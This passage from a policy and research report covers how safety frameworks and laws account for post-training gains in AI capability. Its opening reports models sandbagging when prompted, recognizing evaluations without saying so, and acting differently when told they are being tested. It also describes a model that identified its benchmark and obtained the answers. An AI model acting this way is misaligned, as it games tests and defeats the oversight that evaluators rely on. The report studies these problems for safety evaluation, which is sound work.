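A model may also do worse on a test than in use because it recognizes that it is being tested. This underperformance is hard to detect because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) notes, the model's true ability may be unknown.

There is little direct evidence that models underperform spontaneously. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, says that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that the institute had not found evidence of models attempting it unprompted.

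Evidence that models recognize tests is much stronger. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test is therefore a poor way to measure how often it recognizes one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely few such mentions in its own environments and treats the count as a lower limit.

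*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of behaviour-audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. A judge model scored each transcript using readings of the tested model's internal states, so these figures depend on how well that method works. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic said little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

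*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added a line to a prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes this work as very tentative.

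Most of these results concern how models behave, so they don't show that capability scores are too low. Awareness of being evaluated can even raise a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. A tester therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed number of points. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic lists as limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that its models may have stronger covert capabilities.

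### Forecasting from past enhancements

Perfect elicitation today would still leave out methods that don't exist yet. To allow for those, a developer needs a forecast.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for the risk-assessment organization SaferAI, Lifland, Becker and Campos made an early attempt to forecast how much a released or stolen model would improve as people added new enhancements to it. This differs from the usual trend in AI progress, which compares each new model, using the methods of its day, with older models using older methods.

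They started from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, added some techniques, and recorded when each one appeared. They then adjusted each technique's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) to their guess for an average task. For example, they cut the CEG of text retrieval from a maximum of 43 to 2.

Next they guessed how well each technique combines with earlier ones of the same type. If G is the running total and a new technique has gain g, the new total is

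G × g^c,

where c is 1 if the new gain multiplies in full and 0 if it adds nothing. For tools, they began with a web browser worth a factor of 8. Text retrieval had a c of 0.2, which raised the total to 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Toolformer had a gain of 7 and a c of 0.3, which raised it to about 16.

To combine the five types (tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and training data), they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and discounted each one more heavily than the last:

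total CEG = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13.

The exponents are successive powers of 0.6, which they chose by judgement. With their totals for late 2023 (169, 161, 45, 44 and 16), the formula gives about 45,000. Without the discount, it would give about 860 million, so the assumption about overlap matters more than any single measurement. One of the running totals also appears to contain a mistake, because it jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique listed in the table as adding nothing. Removing the jump would cut the result to about 19,000.

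Plotted over time, the total grew about tenfold a year. The rate depends on the discount.

| Constant used for the discount | Growth in CEG per year |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4-fold |
| 0.45 | 6-fold |
| 0.6 | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 40-fold |

Anthropic's informal estimate for post-training enhancements, a factor of 3 a year, is below this whole range. At a factor of 10 a year, a model would gain a factor of about 3 between developer tests six months apart. If the trend continued for three years, weights that stayed in use would gain a factor of 1,000.

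Lifland and colleagues doubted that the growth would continue. They expected diminishing returns when the base model stays the same, and thought it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as good at competitive programming as GPT-4. They also warned that part of the growth came from using more inference compute. They meant to include only techniques that multiply inference compute by 100 or less, but two entries in their table exceed that limit. On the other hand, they could not include techniques whose compute-equivalent gain (CEG) nobody could calculate.

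They asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously and called the available data insufficient. After working with CEG, they tentatively recommended forecasting raw performance instead. That was good advice, partly because a forecast of raw performance can be checked. Nobody has measured a total CEG for later years, so the tenfold trend has not been tested against later data. Their definition also limited the one-time cost of an enhancement to 10% of the original training cost, which excludes the largest reinforcement learning runs done since.

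### A forecast that came due

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts scores separately for agents with little elicitation and for the best agents available.

They used release dates to predict models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then used the ratings to predict benchmark scores. If x is the release date, z the rating and y the score, then

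z = c × x + d and y = σ(e × z + f),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the data determine c, d, e and f. When they tried this on past results, the typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. Some of those trials covered only two months, so they gave little evidence about longer forecasts.

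The low-elicitation forecast used runs of 17 models in one simple scaffold, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The high-elicitation forecast added the best public results. Scores in the two settings could differ widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

For January 2026, they predicted a score of 54% on that benchmark with little elicitation and 87% with the best elicitation. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026 and lightly elicited ones to reach it in January 2028, which would make better elicitation worth nearly two years of progress.

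Here is how the January forecast compares with results reported in February 2026. The low-elicitation result is for Claude Opus 4.5 in the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent and comes from Wizwand's score collection, *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*. The high-elicitation result is Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, as given in Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*.

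| | Forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Little elicitation | 54% | 77.8% |
| Best elicitation | 87% | 81.4% |
| Difference | 33 points | about 4 points |

The high forecast was about 6 points too optimistic, which is within the method's usual error. The forecast date for reaching 90% was also close. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the reference page *SWE-bench* lists that model's score as 93.9%, averaged over five trials. Some of this accuracy was probably luck, since the 95% interval for the date ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

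The low forecast fell short by almost 24 points. mini-SWE-agent isn't the scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used, but it is also deliberately simple, and Wizwand lists scores of 78.2% and 79% for the same model in two scaffolds that are more elaborate. By 2026 developers had trained their models to reason at length and work as agents, so a plain loop was enough to get most of the performance that had once required a specialized scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their data came mostly from before this change and that progress might be faster than they predicted.

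The method predicted the best performance fairly well but the elicitation gap badly. A developer who had tested a model in a simple scaffold and added the predicted 33 points would have been far too cautious on this benchmark. On other benchmarks, the same approach could be not cautious enough. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues thought this was probably because far fewer people had worked on eliciting performance there. A small gap on a dangerous skill may therefore reflect only a lack of elicitation effort.

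SWE-bench Verified is no longer much use for checking later forecasts. Epoch AI now labels it flawed and has estimated that 5 to 10% of its tasks contain errors, which puts Mythos Preview's score close to the highest that a model could be expected to reach without cheating.

### Old models, new methods

The most direct way to check a forecast of future gains is to retest the model months later with newer methods. The clearest published case is a set of results that Lifland and colleagues collected on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The plain scores date from March 2023, while the GPT-3.5 scores with scaffolds and the best GPT-4 score come from October 2023 papers.

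| Method | When it appeared | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | – | 48.1% | 67% |
| ReAct (reasoning and acting in turns) | October 2022 | 56.9% | – |
| Reflexion (reviewing its own failed attempts) | March 2023 | 68.1% | 91.0% |
| LATS (searching through possible actions) | October 2023 | 86.9% | 94.4% |

GPT-3.5 gained nearly 39 points in about seven months. Roughly 20 of those were available with Reflexion, which appeared in the same month as the plain test, so better elicitation at the time could have produced some of them. The other 19 required a method that did not yet exist. With LATS, GPT-3.5 scored well above the 67% that OpenAI had reported for plain GPT-4, which was trained with an estimated ten times as much compute.

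GPT-4's gain is harder to determine. Three other papers reported scores of 80, 82 and 87% for it without LATS, so LATS added between 7 and 27 points, depending on the starting figure. OpenAI also updated the models it offered under these names during 2023, so both may have changed. LATS also used roughly 168 times as much inference compute as a single answer, so part of the gain came from using more compute.

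When Epoch AI retested models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it didn't publish an average gain. It also changed the scaffold, the software environments and the token limits together, so there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from each.

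## What do safety policies and laws use while there is no metric?

Retesting old models with new methods takes time, and meanwhile developers and lawmakers need rules for when to test a model and how large a safety margin to leave. The rules described here rely on dates, training compute or somebody's judgement, and none of them measures how much elicitation has improved. Several add a safety margin without stating its size.

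### Anthropic's reporting schedule

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and was on version 3.4 by July. It no longer promises a full round of tests after a fourfold rise in Effective Compute or six months of accumulated elicitation improvements. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the public can use, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic gives the evaluation results and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

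Anthropic must write a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, in which case it has 30 days to publish. The new policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable", although the 2024 policy gave one for "notably more capable".

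One advantage of the new system is that each report reassesses older models still on sale. If someone has built a much better scaffold for one of them, the next report ought to cover it. But a better scaffold would not normally bring that report forward. Each report also describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If the scaffold appears the day after that date and the next report comes six months after the last, the public could wait seven months for Anthropic's assessment. Post-training enhancements would add a factor of about 1.9 in that time, at the factor of 3 a year that Anthropic informally estimates.

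Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not restore a metric for elicitation gains. Anthropic has known about the gap since at least October 2024, when it admitted that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin it had promised. The admission is still in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it used rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk at the time but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary" in future.

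### A threshold of doubled progress

Version 3.4 puts a number on the speed of progress. Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

For this second route, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in "aggregate capabilities" at twice the normal rate. It compares the new rate with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling and that the trend would lead to even faster progress.

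Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate therefore brings an effective scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81.

The example has no factor for post-training. Including Anthropic's earlier estimate of 3 as a factor would make it 27-fold for a normal year and 729-fold for a doubled one. The threshold concerns aggregate capabilities, so gains from fine-tuning or longer reasoning count if they raise a model's scores, but only as part of the total. Anthropic's slope ratio has the same limitation.

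Anthropic has had to clarify the threshold twice. In April it explained that it meant double the progress, not double the productivity of researchers, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the results. In July it addressed a harder case, in which AI speeds up research a great deal but other causes slow it down, so the overall rate stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, since the steady trend might continue. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

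OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a comparable threshold in calendar time. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3 in four weeks. A "superhuman research-scientist agent" would also meet the definition. If a normal year is a 9-fold scale-up, a year at five times the speed is 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, which is far above Anthropic's 81-fold. But OpenAI's threshold does count post-training progress, since the step from o1 to o3 involved much more reasoning training.

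### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, resembled Anthropic's old rule. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, includes neither trigger in its rules for assessing risk. The company now fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside Google. For later versions, it runs a smaller check when it completes a post-training run, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin. It does another full assessment only if the model has materially improved and the improvement could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk.

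Checking after a post-training run makes more sense than waiting for a scheduled date, because the developer has just changed the model. This would catch a round of fine-tuning but could miss a new scaffold, which requires no training. General benchmarks are also poor at detecting a gain in one dangerous skill. Google DeepMind may add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests at this stage, but the framework doesn't require them.

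The company leaves room for later gains by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below the levels it considers critical. It calls the gap a "safety buffer" but doesn't specify its size. The thresholds are meant to provide warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company's testers try to use suitable scaffolding and inference compute so that they measure the systems people are likely to build, not just the bare model. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the thresholds.

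Google DeepMind may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Sometimes this will be right because the first threshold was too low. But there is no stated method for choosing the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the change corrects a mistake or is just convenient.

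The framework sensibly treats elicitation for machine-learning research differently from elicitation for most other dangers. For most dangers, other people may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than the company's testers do, so the tests need to be conservative. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to use its models for machine-learning research. It therefore also looks at how much its models have sped up its own work, which provides evidence from months of real use that few evaluations can match.

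### OpenAI and doubt as a margin

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a similar statement from the 2025 framework. It also reports that OpenAI planned to rely on evaluations that need few resources and scale easily, and to run rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. OpenAI's reason was that it was releasing better models more frequently, because reasoning methods could unlock new capabilities with less training.

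OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving a figure. Its example is that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. The 2025 framework takes a similar approach to sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real conditions. OpenAI would either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or use a conservative upper bound on the score the model would get without sandbagging, though such a bound is hard to establish.

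The rule about doubt applied in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this judgement on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Under the April 2025 text, a Critical finding requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

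Anthropic had reached a similar position in February. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research, but found this increasingly difficult to show and called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that this precaution would not depend on whether a model was judged to have crossed the threshold.

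Acting on doubt is probably the best of the substitutes, because the developer doesn't have to estimate the elicitation gap. But a tester with a poor scaffold may feel confident when they shouldn't, and then the rule never applies. Also, as models improve, testers will be able to rule out less, until every strong model counts as over the threshold. The rule will then no longer separate models slightly over the threshold from those far over it.

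### How twelve companies scored

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

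One criterion is how a company factors post-training enhancements into its capability assessments. To do well on it, the company should document its methods for including them, state the size of a margin for enhancements that arrive after the test, or do both. It should justify the margin with forecasts based on the pace of past enhancements. It should also account for the type of model, because extra inference compute can improve reasoning models much more than others.

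The table gives the scores on this criterion and two related ones: whether the company's elicitation matches what attackers could do, and how often the company repeats its tests.

| Company | Post-training enhancements | Elicitation matches attackers | Frequency of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 90% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 50% | 10% |
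| Meta | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Half of the companies scored zero on enhancements, and the median was 5%. OpenAI's case shows why the criterion needs to be separate, because it gave the best account of how to elicit capability on the day of a test but said much less about what might happen afterwards. Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, but did not describe how it factored enhancements into the results.

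Even the two best answers fell well short of a measurement. Anthropic took "widely accessible" enhancements into account. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, another calendar interval, to see how far fine-tuning and tools had advanced.

Stelling and colleagues also criticise vague thresholds. Many companies set theirs at "meaningful uplift" (help to someone trying to cause harm) without explaining how much help is meaningful. They can't specify a margin either, because nobody can say how far a model scored below an undefined threshold. Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10% or less on watching for changes outside the model, such as elicitation becoming cheaper.

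These scores describe what companies wrote, and a company may do more than it promises. The scores also involve judgement. Anthropic's row is for version 2.2 of its policy, so its 100% for frequency reflects compute and calendar triggers that it has since dropped. The criterion on enhancements makes up only about 0.75% of the total score, so a company could come first overall without scoring well on it.

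### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53, from 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, as did a 2023 US executive order that the government has since revoked.

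The laws are meant to count some of the work done after pre-training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) quotes a passage of the AI Act that adds up all the compute a developer uses to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's law likewise adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

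These rules capture post-training that uses a lot of compute, such as a large run of reinforcement learning, but hardly count methods that use little. The verifier for school mathematics problems, for example, added only 0.05% to the training compute but had a CEG of more than 26. If a developer added such a verifier to a model trained on 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the official count would rise to 2.001 × 10²⁴, a fifth of the European threshold. But on those problems the model would perform like one trained with more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold.

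A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model with 1% of the original compute would use less than a thirtieth of the Commission's one-third threshold, however much the model improved. Prompts, scaffolds and longer thinking during use add nothing to the compute count. The thresholds can also miss leading models, and California's would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Both jurisdictions also refer to the companies' own safety policies, which could in principle cover what the count leaves out. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, agree to elicit a model's capabilities about as well as realistic misusers could. They also agree to leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but they choose its size. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework and can be fined up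 to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear. If a company has promised only an "appropriate" margin, a regulator would struggle to show that it broke the promise.

### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler recognize that compute is a crude measure. Compute predicts a model's error on text, that error predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imprecise. They therefore defend a compute threshold only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine. They argue that tests of what a model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs.

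Compute suits that purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while a regulator can still ask for precautions such as better security. It is easy to calculate, and the company that supplies the chips can confirm it without seeing the model. A developer can game a benchmark score without making the model less capable, but for a given method, cutting compute usually makes the model worse. The threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10²⁵ run costs about $7 million and for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million. They agree that Effective Compute and capability tests track risk more closely, but consider them much harder to measure.

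They would count only pre-training compute, partly because scaling laws described performance as a function of pre-training compute and not of fine-tuning. Researchers have since published such curves for reinforcement learning, though only for particular methods and tasks. They also considered fine-tuning too small to matter, usually about 1% of pre-training compute and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. That was fair in 2024, but reinforcement learning can now take more chip time than pre-training, as it did for Beam. Their practical objection holds up better today. Many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and recounting compute and repeating the tests each time would be a heavy burden. But there is now a good case for counting reinforcement learning done by the original developer, which usually knows how much compute it used.

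Heim and Koessler would account for enhancements indirectly, when setting the compute threshold. They cite estimates that enhancements can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. Suppose a regulator wants to catch every model that could be made to perform like an unenhanced model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If enhancements are worth a factor of 5, the threshold should be 2 × 10²⁵. If they are worth a factor of 20, it should be 5 × 10²⁴, which at Heim and Koessler's prices would apply to training runs costing about $3.5 million. The choice between these thresholds depends on the gain from enhancements, which nobody can measure well. A low threshold would bring in many harmless models and small companies, and a high one would miss some models that become dangerous later.

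They also recommend retesting enhanced versions periodically, and whenever the changes amount to a new family of models. So even a well-placed compute threshold needs a second rule for when to retest.

### The case for looking beyond the model

Goemans and colleagues argued in June 2026 that rules based on a model's own capabilities are becoming less effective. They describe three sources of improvement outside the base model. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning. Asset gain comes from resources the developer never had, such as classified data or a government's private cyber range.

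Extra inference compute can let a weaker model match a stronger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. DeepSeek's weights are public, so if extra tokens can close the gap, safeguards on the best private models offer less protection.

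Scaffolds spread even more easily, since anyone can copy one once its design is known. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for its own attacks. Asset gain is the hardest to judge. Goemans and colleagues cite a 1,000-fold gain from specialised data in Davidson and colleagues' survey to show that it could be large, but the survey's estimates of that size are unreliable.

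Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model still limits capability and that most of the impressive scaffolds used leading models. But they point out that more people can reach a dangerous level as cheaper models improve, even if the most capable systems still depend on the best models. I find this persuasive for hacking, where attackers can buy tokens and copy scaffolds. It is less clear for biological weapons, where laboratory skill may matter more than another scaffold.

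For developers, they suggest asking what a given attacker with known resources could get out of a model in a given time, instead of what the model can do at most. Testers can at least begin to answer this narrower question. They also suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code sites and social media for new techniques, and retest released models when one appears. This is better than retesting on a fixed date because the test follows the event that made the old result obsolete, though it won't catch a method that an attacker keeps private.

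Goemans and colleagues would also spread some of the responsibility beyond model developers. A company that builds a coding agent much more capable than its underlying model knows that system best, so it should run some of the safety tests. Cloud providers could watch for unusual amounts of inference compute combined with signs of dangerous content. The researchers concede that privacy law, cost and technical limits may rule out much of this, and that regulators would struggle to identify the few risky systems among a very large number of harmless ones. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would share its burden with other companies under these proposals, but they want the new rules to complement those for model developers, not replace them.

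The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Heim and Koessler use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, while Goemans and colleagues mostly address what happens after that examination. They differ over models below the compute threshold. If a small open model with a good scaffold and a large token budget can do serious harm, the threshold would exempt its developer from the tests that might have revealed the danger.

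## What research would let such a metric set an evaluation threshold?

Every rule in use leaves the size of the safety margin to judgement. To calculate it instead, researchers would need common reporting, controlled experiments, calibration on models of known ability, recorded forecasts, and evidence about real harm. The later work mostly builds on the earlier. For example, a forecaster can't learn from past gains if nobody recorded how the testers got them.

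### Recording how each test was run

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often published evaluations report their settings. They found 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept the 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. An AI model extracted the details from the full text of 4,766 papers and the abstracts of the rest.

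| What a reader needs to know | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% of full texts |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, for models that have it | 21.2% of full texts, 2.2% of abstracts |
| Date of the test | 18.4% of full texts |
| Whether the model had tools, if it could use them | 5.6% of full texts |
| Every setting that applied | 1.18% of full texts |

The last figure has improved from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00% for those from 2026. About two thirds of the full texts come from medicine and education, so they are better evidence of academic habits than of developers' safety tests.

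Missing test dates are the most serious problem here, because an undated score can't be used to track how elicitation improved over time. Where a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication. With that assumption, the median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points.

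Developers' reports have a similar weakness. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. All three listed the elicitation conditions poorly. The comparison uses the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Under this standard, developers should report the elicitation techniques, results under other test conditions, and predictions of near-term performance.

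This would be easy to fix. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist that journals could require now, and its three core items would take about two sentences in most papers. For forecasting, testers should also record how long they spent improving the setup and what they tried without success. METR did part of this in 2024 by disclosing how little time it had spent on the prompt for raw GPT-4.

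### Varying size, method and effort together

Better records won't separate the effects of causes that always change together. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to explain how a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified could fall to about 10% through nine changes, such as turning off reasoning or removing tools. They found direct measurements for only three of the nine changes, and in all three measurements the model had changed too.

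Davidson and colleagues called for controlled experiments to solve this problem. Researchers would use one model family for both the plain and enhanced versions, choose the benchmarks in advance, and test several model sizes. They would also combine methods to find out how quickly returns diminish and whether the total gain has a ceiling.

A rough estimate suggests that this is feasible. Suppose a team has four sizes of one model and five methods: fine-tuning, a better prompt, tools, a new scaffold, and choosing among several answers. Turning each method on or off gives 32 combinations per model. A standard statistical design needs only 16 of them to estimate the gain from each method and the interaction between each pair, as long as interactions among three or more methods are negligible. Testing four models in 16 combinations, on 100 tasks with three attempts at each, would take 19,200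 runs, slightly fewer than the Holistic Agent Leaderboard collected.

AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each. At that rate, the experiment would cost about $192,000, plus the fine-tuning. If the agent doesn't know its token budget, one long run also gives a score for each smaller budget, so those need no extra runs. The team should publish the result of every task so that others can later convert the gains into index points or training compute.

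Guidance on doing this carefully already exists. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells researchers to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into development. UK AISI's teams also report negative results to one another. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, draws on work by government bodies in the network and advises splitting the tasks three ways. Testers explore freely on two to five tasks, tune their methods on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score.

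On a small benchmark, that split leaves too few tasks for the final score. If a model solves about half of 25 tasks, the margin of error is about 20 points either way. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute number of tasks matters more. The 100 tasks in the costing would therefore all have to count toward the final score, with others set aside for tuning. The network's guidance also leaves most of the detail on agents to other documents, although scaffolds and long runs have produced some of the largest gains.

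The same experiment could test an idea from METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines, which sort a model's failures into three types. Spurious failures have an easy fix, as when an agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. Tradeoffs have a fix that works for one task but may cause problems on others. Testers repair spurious failures even during the final test, or count those runs as successes, so the score estimates what a moderate amount of further work would achieve.

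METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not checked that the three types of failure behave as it expected. Researchers could check by sorting failures by type and then seeing which disappear as elicitation improves. Suppose 80% of spurious failures disappeared within six months but only 10% of real ones. A model with 42 successes, 10 spurious failures and 48 real ones would then probably reach about 55 successes. Unlike a trend line, this forecast would be based on the model's own transcripts.

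Universities and government institutes could do all of this research on open-weight models. Only the developers, or people working inside them, could repeat it on the largest private models.

### Calibrating the testers

A controlled experiment compares methods, but it doesn't measure how much ability they all missed. Password-locked models can help because researchers know the models' full ability. Fine-tuning has recovered most of the hidden ability on some tasks but not others. *The Elicitation Game* compares elicitation techniques on such models and introduces a new way of training them. But these studies mostly test techniques one at a time, whereas a developer relies on a team that uses many techniques and then makes a judgement.

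METR suggested running a whole evaluation on a locked model to confirm that the lock doesn't affect the final score, but didn't require it. In a stricter, blind version, a government institute could lock some models and send them to a developer's testers, who would report a score that they were 95% sure each model could not exceed. The institute would then reveal the true ceilings.

This would take many models. If the testers' limits held for 20 out of 20 models, their true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing that it was below 5% would take 59 models with no failures. Small open-weight models would make that practical. As a precedent from another kind of audit, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with known differences in how they treated two groups, then measured how accurately an auditor could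 estimate those differences. A good record on small locked models would still be weaker evidence about a large model that hides an ability without anyone having intended it to.

### Recording forecasts before the result is known

Calibration concerns what a model can do with today's methods. To estimate what it could do with future methods, testers need a record of forecasts they wrote down in advance. METR's guidelines call for evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and someone later compares the model's actual performance with the projection. STREAM also calls for developers to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered it beforehand.

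The scoring rule should match the purpose. If q is the forecast for the 95th percentile of the gain and y is the gain that occurs, a standard penalty is

0.95 × (y − q) if y is greater than q, and 0.05 × (q − y) otherwise.

Each point by which the forecast is too low adds 19 times as much to the penalty as a point by which it is too high. Forecasting 20 when the gain is 8 gives a penalty of 0.6, while forecasting 16 when the gain is 21 gives 4.75. Over many forecasts, forecasters keep their average penalty low by reporting the 95th percentile honestly.

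A developer that tests one model twice a year would need ten years to collect 20 forecasts. Forecasting many models and benchmarks at once would be faster, but a single new scaffold could raise all the scores, so 20 forecasts might be little more informative than two or three. Because useful evidence would accumulate slowly, developers have reason to start now. They could include a numerical forecast in every model report or leave it sealed with an outside body. They would also have to keep old models available for retesting.

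Davidson and colleagues also ask who discovered past enhancements and what resources they needed. If most came from small academic teams, a developer should expect outsiders to keep finding them, but if most came from companies with large computing budgets, a developer that keeps its weights secure has less reason to worry about outsiders.

### Connecting scores to real harm

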